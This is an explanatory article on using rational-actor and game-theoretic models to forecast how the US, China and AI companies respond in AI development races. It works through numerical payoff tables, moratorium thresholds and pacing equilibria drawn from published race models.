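# Forecasting how rivals respond in AI development races with rational-actor models

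## What it means to forecast a rival from its interests

A rational-actor model treats each player, usually a state or a company, as having stable preferences and beliefs and choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. Economists use such models to study price wars, and scholars of international relations use them to study arms races. People arguing about AI policy use them mostly to predict whether one side will slow its AI development if the other does. A forecaster who reasons from interests works out what the rival wants and predicts the move that would best serve those wants.

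The United States and China compete as states, while companies compete within and across the two countries, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. After the two countries' September 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The summit produced a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without resolving their disputes over AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even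 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

American arguments against pausing AI development already assume that China would keep going. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, as the Chinese state-run *Global Times* reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Trump opposes slowing for the same reason, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. If the three men are wrong about China, a pause would do much less harm than they suppose.

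Export controls also depend on a forecast, because their value to Washington depends on how Beijing responds. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives 16 November as the date the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response, and China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires later in the month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) bases a bargaining strategy on a similar forecast. Salib predicts that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

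Companies face the same problem when they decide how much to spend on safety. A firm that holds a model back for testing loses customers to rivals that don't. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners. Amodei expects the opposite in some cases, because a firm known for good practice attracts recruits and its competitors then copy the practice. At least one case may support him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Brundage and Amodei both reason from commercial interest but disagree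 about what the market rewards.

### The five steps

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it would "completely rationally make sense for both sides to keep pushing the technology forward", given its economic and military value and absent very strong evidence of danger. That remark contains most of a rational-actor forecast. In a full forecast, the forecaster names the players, sets their payoffs, assigns their beliefs, solves the game and reads off the rival's response. The game below shows how this works with two players, two moves and arbitrary numbers.

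The players are the United States and China. The forecaster treats each as a unitary actor, as if it had a single will. Each chooses once whether to slow or race, without knowing the other's choice.

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Suppose each country values a mutual slowdown at 6. Racing while the other slows is worth 10, since the racer will probably be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. The extra value of reaching AGI before a rival is called the first-mover advantage. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 5, because winning is uncertain and racing is expensive. Slowing while the other races is worth 3, since the slower country can still adopt what the faster one builds. An AI disaster would subtract 20 from each country's payoff.

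The next input is what each government believes. Suppose both think that a disaster has a 10 percent chance if either country races and no chance if both slow, and each knows the other thinks so. The expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is subtracted from the payoffs in every outcome where either country races. The table lists the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China slows | China races |
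|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the United States slows, China gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If the United States races, China gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for China, meaning it is best whatever the United States does. The payoffs are symmetric, so racing is dominant for the United States too. Both countries race and get 3 each. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither country gains by changing only its own choice, yet each would get 6 if both slowed. A game in which defecting (here, racing) is dominant but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection is called a prisoner's dilemma.

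The last step is to read off China's response. China races if the United States slows, so the answer to the opening question is no.

Now keep every value as it was and raise the believed chance of disaster to 25 percent. The expected loss becomes 5.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

China now does better by matching the United States, since it gets 6 rather than 5 by slowing if the United States slows, and 0 rather than −2 by racing if the United States races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. The forecast therefore depends on what China expects. China will slow if it sees the United States slow and trusts it to stay slow, and otherwise it will race. The switch from the previous game to this one happens at a believed risk of 20 percent, where 10 −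 20*p* equals 6. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a switch between the same two games in a more general model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Interests and beliefs

An interest is what a player wants, and a belief is what the player thinks is true. China's interests were the same in both tables, but a change of belief reversed the predicted response. A forecaster who knows a rival's interests perfectly can therefore still get its move wrong.

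In the actual race, the United States and China seem to hold different beliefs. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that American AI leaders think a runaway feedback loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might be close. Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, think it is a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Chan asks why China would accept a slowdown to avert a crisis that it does not see coming.

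To illustrate Chan's point in the invented game, suppose the United States puts the risk at 25 percent and China puts it at 10 percent. China then races whatever the United States does. An American government that knows this would get −2 from slowing and 0 from racing, so it races too. But an American forecaster who assumes that Beijing shares the 25 percent estimate will think a mutual slowdown is achievable. Chan complains that AI safety experts too often make this assumption. His account of Chinese beliefs is one analyst's reading, and he sees some limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale dangers more seriously, beginning with cyberattacks. In Shenzhen Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control at all times, but a leader with either risk estimate could say that.

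Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks and benefits alike, and they list differing perceptions among their model's omissions. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues shows how much this omission can matter. Even if AGI never enables a strike that disarms a nuclear rival, a government may attack first if it fears that its opponent is about to gain that capability.

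Payoffs also reflect beliefs about technology, some of which can be checked by measurement. The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, roughly twice the present gap, if they could not follow closely behind American work, which they do partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The estimate is rough because it starts from a roughly 16-fold American advantage in computing power and relies on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps. If it is about right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese progress to some extent without any decision by Beijing, and the United States would lose less by slowing alone than the tables assume. If the American value of slowing alone is raised from 3 to 6, a United States that puts the risk at 25 percent does better to slow even if China races, with a payoff of 1 instead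 of 0. The American choice would then no longer depend on China's response, although the outcome still would.

### Explaining, advising and forecasting

An analyst can use the same game to explain a move a rival has already made, to advise a player on its own move, or to forecast what the rival will do. Success at explaining or advising is weak evidence that the model can forecast.

Explanation is the easiest of these, because the analyst already knows what the rival did and can look for payoffs that produce it. Beijing responded to the new chip rules of November by threatening countermeasures and, two days after the rules came out, giving Trump an airport welcome of a kind that China's leader almost never gives. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that divisions inside the American administration were driving the curbs, which gave China a reason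 to keep the president friendly. That explanation is plausible, but if Beijing had cut off mineral exports the same week, an interest in deterring further curbs would have explained it equally well. The analyst has the same freedom in the invented game, where a believed risk of 10 percent explains why China races and one of 25 percent explains why it slows after the United States does. The fit is weak evidence unless the analyst sets the number before the rival moves.

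Advice can be good even when nobody knows what the rival will do. In the first table, the United States should race whether China races or slows, so an adviser can recommend racing without forecasting China's choice, and the recommendation should not later be counted as a forecast. Abraham and colleagues built their model to help policymakers compare the outcomes of alternative strategies. One of their conclusions is that ways of verifying a rival's restraint make cooperation easier to sustain. This can help a negotiator, but it does not give the probability that China will show restraint next year.

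A forecast must be specific enough that events could prove it wrong. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American AI companies call for a slowdown because they are ahead and nervous, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He gave no date or probability and didn't say what would count as slowing down. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators does not refute him, since a company can do that without slowing down. Elon Musk's suggestion that companies might continue research but withhold new capabilities from the public could support or contradict Ma's prediction, depending on how slowing down is defined.

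Forecasts succeed if their probabilities, stated beforehand, score better than a simple baseline. For example, someone might say in mid-November 2026 that if Washington issues no further chip rules before 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce ends, there is an 80 percent chance that China will still allow gallium exports to the United States on that day. This is a conditional forecast, a probability for the rival's move given a stated action by one's own side. It is commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the exports continue, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a baseline of 60 percent scores 0.16. If they stop, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the baseline 0.36. One event gives little evidence of skill, so a fair comparison uses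 average scores over many forecasts.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal in this race. The crudest baseline is that rivals will keep doing what they have been doing. China has been racing, and the prisoner's dilemma predicts that it will race, so each further month of Chinese effort fits both the model and the baseline. The model improves on the baseline only if it predicts a change before it happens or gives more accurate probabilities of one. Nobody can score forecasts on the opening question, how China would respond to an American slowdown, until the United States slows down, so for now the evidence on such forecasts has to come largely from other contests and from experiments.

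## How race models turn payoffs into a predicted response

The payoffs in the invented game were arbitrary. Researchers who model the AI race usually derive payoffs from a few underlying quantities, such as the value of finishing first and the damage from a disaster, so a reader can see how much the forecast depends on each. The game that Abraham and colleagues published at RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses only four such quantities.

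### From first-mover advantage to forecast

Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive *A*. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI that somebody else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country develops it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

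If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, each country expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 when both keep to the baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus *c*. Its slower rival expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, minus *c*. When both accelerate, the chances are even again and each expects 60 minus *c*. When *c* = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff listed first.

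| | China: baseline | China: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **US: accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

A country that accelerates gets a payoff of 66 instead of 60 if its rival shows restraint, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival also accelerates. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both countries accelerate and get 50, when they could have had 60 if both had shown restraint.

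If *c* rises to 20, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching its rival. Holding back yields 60 against a restrained rival, compared with 56 for accelerating, but against an accelerating rival it still yields only 24, compared with 40 for accelerating.

The general condition comes from comparing the two payoffs available against a restrained rival. Accelerating is better when (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* is greater than 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, which rearranges to

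(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The expected gain from accelerating is the product of the two. In the example it is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the forecast changes when *c* passes 16.

If its rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating is better by 16 however bad the disaster is. The model therefore predicts that if the United States accelerates, China will accelerate for any positive *c*. The forecast is more fragile if the United States holds back, because China's response then depends on whether *c* is above or below 16.

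Nobody can measure *c*, which combines the chance of a disaster with the damage it would do. If both governments count a disaster as a loss of 200, then *c* = 10 means that accelerating adds a 5 percent chance of disaster, and *c* = 20 means that it adds 10 percent. The forecast changes at 8 percent. No one has built AGI, so there is no accident record to show whether 5 or 10 percent is closer to the truth. The forecast is also sensitive to other inputs. With *c* at 10, raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the gain from accelerating to 8 and turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Raising *B* from 20 to 60 does the same.

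The sturdy forecast depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. Suppose the cost is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do. If both accelerate, each gets 30, so a country facing an accelerating rival does better by holding back, which gives it 34. A country that accelerates alone still gets 66. China's best response is then to do the opposite of whatever the United States does, a pattern game theorists call chicken.

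### More rivals and better-informed rivals

Formal models of this trade-off between speed and safety go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each of *n* development teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

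Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* measures how much capability matters. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more when capability matters more, because cutting corners then raises their chance of winning by less.

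Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1, its maximum, and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it sets its safety level by its lead over the second team. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 means a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.25 means 0.25. We can therefore predict, without knowing exact payoffs, that a leader takes fewer precautions as the second team catches up. We would then expect American developers to become less careful as the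 seven-month Chinese lag shrinks. Researchers could test this if they agreed on how to measure carefulness.

More teams usually mean more danger in this model, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

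In Polborn's (2025) model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every player ends up with a working system and uses it to compete for a prize. Looser restrictions make a system stronger, but if any player's restrictions are looser than some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is more careful than its rivals weakens its own system without reducing the risk, because the risk depends only on the loosest system. All players therefore settle on the same level of looseness. The loosest possible level is always an equilibrium, and whether other levels are too depends only on the most reckless player's values. A forecaster using this model could therefore study only the most reckless government.

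In Polborn's model, a race between two players is the worst case, provided the most reckless player values winning less than it fears catastrophe. As more players join, slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to decide who wins, so players are less tempted to do it.

Polborn has since reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of restraint is lost competitive strength, whereas here safety and speed draw on the same resources. Both assumptions look reasonable for AI companies, which hold models back and also ration computing power. Yet the two models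 give opposite predictions about how a new Chinese competitor would affect safety.

In the 2026 model, a firm also expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the chance of catastrophe, only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, the firm expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off but races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

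An invented example shows why a firm might race to build AGI even when it expects a loss from building it. Suppose five firms are racing and AGI has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it. A safe win is worth 10 to a firm, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −30. The expected value of building AGI is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. If the firm quits, the other four carry on and it expects −12. If it stays, it has a one in five chance of winning and expects −10.8, so it stays. An observer would be wrong to infer from this that the firm thinks AGI is worth building.

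In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it reduces the danger below the critical market size and increases it above. With few competitors, firms can put part of the extra money into safety, so restricting their computing power might make AGI more dangerous. An American forecasting the effects of chip controls would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

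Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict a different response to restraint than the RAND prisoner's dilemma does. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. Their model lets a firm ease off slightly by dividing its budget differently, which a game with two moves does not allow. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators only loosely resembles the predicted slowdown. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because common rules would relieve each of them of pressure to sacrifice safety. An AI company's call for a slowdown could therefore reflect fear of the technology, commercial interest or both.

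### How bad a disaster must be before states pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., preprint, May 2026) reverses the RAND question by calculating how severe a disaster would have to be for a moratorium on artificial superintelligence to serve a state's own interests. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

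In this model, a frontrunner state and a laggard state each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. Here *C* can be many times the value of winning, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory.

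The appendix gives two thresholds. Write *r* for the risk from racing, *σ* for uncertainty about the technology, *k* for *r*/*σ* and *q* for the rival's chance of winning if both states pause. A state answers a pause with a pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᵏ)*q*/*r* − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (1 − *r*)*W*(eᵏ − 1)*q*/*r* − 1.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), with the lower of the paper's two settings for uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second is about 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The RAND game never predicts this while accelerating improves a country's odds of being first, however bad a catastrophe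 would be.

A lead changes these forecasts. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and catastrophe costs 3. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard races either way, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. So if the United States leads, the forecast is that China would not follow an American pause. If the two countries were level and the cost of catastrophe were the same, China would follow, provided it trusted the pause to last.

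A pause in this model, however, is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. Two states that both pause still produce a superintelligence and a winner, and the result is always safe. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time. The model therefore makes restraint look like a smaller sacrifice than a real ban would be.

The models also classify the same conduct differently. Roussel and colleagues count continued development with standard safety as racing. In the RAND game, normal development with the usual precautions is closer to the baseline, which is the cooperative move. If the United States slowed down and China carried on as before, a forecaster could score China as defecting under Roussel and colleagues' model but cooperating under RAND's.

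### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the public argument is about whether to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, rejects that label using a model in which two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If the race is safe, the winner gets *V* and the loser gets −*V*. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose *D*. A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. This is below 0 when *p* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), and each side then prefers that neither build. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, a ratio the author finds plausible, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a coordination game.

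The post answers Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote in 2026 that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can fire back if attacked. Ash argues that, on the safety movement's own view, building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that abstains has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it. The 50% figure fits the post's model only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

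Ash is right that a trusting side would lose heavily to a cheat, but that loss doesn't appear in the formula for the switch. A prisoner's dilemma requires each side to want to build even when certain that the other will not. Fear of cheating also arises in a coordination game, where it can keep both sides racing too. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and if they are right, this fear will be hard to remove. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game still matters to a forecaster who wants to know what good inspections would achieve. Inspections could change the rival's move in a coordination game, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the rival races even if it can see that the other side has stopped.

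Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a better argument in 2024, which the post also quotes. He wrote that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. In the post's model, the discovery that raises *D* in a leader's eyes also raises *V*, and if the two rise in proportion, the switch stays where it was. A commenter on the post adds that the value of winning might equal or exceed the loss from doom for someone who counts a whole future run on their own values as part of the prize. The switch would then come at 50 percent or higher, about where Ash put it.

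There is a simpler case for the label that doesn't require such an enormous prize. At the nine-to-one ratio, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent will build regardless of what its rival does. If Chan has read Beijing correctly, China's estimate may well be that low. The post's evidence about beliefs comes mostly from the heads of Western AI companies, including Amodei and Musk, who have given figures of 10 percent or more. Its author concludes that, by the executives' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. But the executives don't decide what China does. The better-supported guess at present is that racing is Beijing's dominant strategy, though the evidence about what Chinese leaders think is thin.

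The fact that both countries are racing doesn't show which of the two games they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, explains why the two countries are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AGI could bring a global catastrophe. The explanation uses a continuous-time model in which each side may act early to pre-empt the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good for the racers even on selfish grounds. If Grace is right, the racers may be misjudging their own interests, and a forecaster who works out what would serve them best will wrongly predict restraint.

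Some of the disagreement is probably about wording. A commenter on *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, an earlier post by the same author, suspected that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that the best move depends on what others do. In an actual prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best move whatever the others do.

### Where the inputs come from

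| Model | Inputs that drive the forecast | Values drawn from data |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Payoffs from being first and second; slower side's chance of winning; shared cost | None |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams; enmity; importance of capability; what teams know | None |
| Polborn | Most reckless player's value for winning; how decisive strength is; how fast risk rises; number of players | None |
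| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms; resources per firm | The abstract gives directions of change, no figures |
| Roussel and colleagues | Cost of catastrophe; winner's advantage; capability gap; uncertainty; risk from racing | Risk from racing, set at 15 percent with the help of expert surveys |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Chance of losing control; ratio of disaster to victory | Executives' stated chances; nothing for the ratio |

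Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year to the world, but they don't use it to set *A*. It would help little anyway, because the forecast depends on how much more the first country gets than the second. The capability gap is easier to measure, and Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is one attempt. To use it, a forecaster would still have to know how much a seven-month lead raises the chance of winning.

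The 15 percent in the moratorium model is a judgement informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They also note that median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. If the model used 5 percent and kept the states equally capable, the two thresholds would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.9 and 5.2. A state that thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good would then race instead of matching a pause. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and summits since 2023 as signs that *C*, the perceived severity of catastrophe, is rising. This evidence suggests a direction, but it doesn't show whether *C* is above or below either threshold, and none of it records what Chinese leaders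 believe.

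## When one model allows several responses

A forecaster who knew every payoff in the RAND game might still be unable to predict what China will do. When *c*, the shared cost of accelerating, is 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, so the payoffs imply that the two countries will match each other but not at which pace. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and it often gets harder when players can watch each other and respond over time.

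### Restraint backed by a threat

Abraham and colleagues extended their game to an indefinite number of rounds. In each round, each country picks the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, and both countries collect an interim return on their ordinary AI progress and play again. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and play ends. The interim return is *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline and *D* for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*.

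Suppose both countries start at the baseline, and both will accelerate for good if either ever does. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Restraint is then an equilibrium when

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is how much better lasting restraint is than a lasting race, and the right side is what a country gains by starting that race one round before its rival.

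With the earlier values that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10) and invented interim returns of *C* = 3, *D* = 1, *E* = 0 and *F* = 5, the outcome depends on *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the left side is 12 and the right side is 10, so restraint holds. If *p* is 0.2, the two sides are 10.5 and 13.6, so each country would cheat. The outcome switches at a *p* of about 0.39. Restraint depends entirely on the threat, because it would fail at every *p* if each country had to choose one pace and keep to it.

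A low *p* means that AGI will probably arrive before the rival can retaliate. A government that expects AGI within months therefore has less reason to fear punishment for cheating than one that expects it in decades. Restraint would also fail in a prisoner's dilemma if both countries knew which round was the last. Neither country can punish cheating in the last round, so both accelerate then. Because they will accelerate then regardless, cheating in the round before also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

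Racing from the first round is also an equilibrium for any *p*, because a country does best to accelerate if its rival always does. When *p* is 0.5, the model therefore allows both permanent restraint and permanent racing.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If a game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. For example, the United States and China could alternate between fast and slow years, or one could hold back twice as often as the other. The theorem fits this race only roughly, because AGI would end the game, and it fits best when *p* is close to 1.

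### Firms that keep pace with safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without a government making them. They begin with strategies that depend only on the current state of the firms' capabilities and of safety research. This rules out grim triggers, which depend on a rival's past behavior. Many of the folk theorem's equilibria disappear, but for some parameter values two very different ones remain.

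At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk generally rises with the gap. During a pause, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

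A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed, where *α* is larger than *β*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of play. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

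The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, rising risk. Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1. If both firms slow from full speed to 0.5, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 in profit growth. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α* = 1. These two numbers divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

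If the effective hazard is below 0.5, a firm loses more than it gains by slowing, even if its rival slows too, so only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, a firm gains by slowing only if its rival also slows, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so everyone always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits, the wider the range of risks for which the model gives no single forecast.

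Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, inside the middle region. The leader is at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to speed *g*, the follower races until it catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower then slows too, and both stay safe. In the racing equilibrium, it keeps racing, so the leader has lost its lead and gained only a short period of safety. Slowing is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so the leader never slows. If the leader could count on the follower to pace, slowing would be worth about 0.370.

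The follower races at first in both equilibria, which differ only in what it does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, and China kept racing for months after an American slowdown, that would be consistent with either equilibrium. An American government that took it as proof of bad faith might abandon a slowdown that was about to work.

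Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader races forever if safety research is so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting for it. Faster safety research, greater risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

If firms can also respond to past conduct, more patterns of behavior are possible, and for some parameter values both firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. But some conclusions hold in every equilibrium. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level with the threshold always race. Under other conditions, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a ceiling on the chance of disaster by any given date. A forecaster can use that ceiling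 without guessing which equilibrium the firms will play.

### What a rival cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability as it grows, but AI companies train and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, poses no danger and is hidden from the rival. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can react.

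If we keep the same values and assume a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing honestly is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 units of time and 0.410 with a lag of 1 unit. Pacing collapses once the lag exceeds about 0.61. The units are arbitrary, so we can't infer from this number how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate. Above the upper cutoff, where a firm would slow even if its rival didn't, pacing survives any lag.

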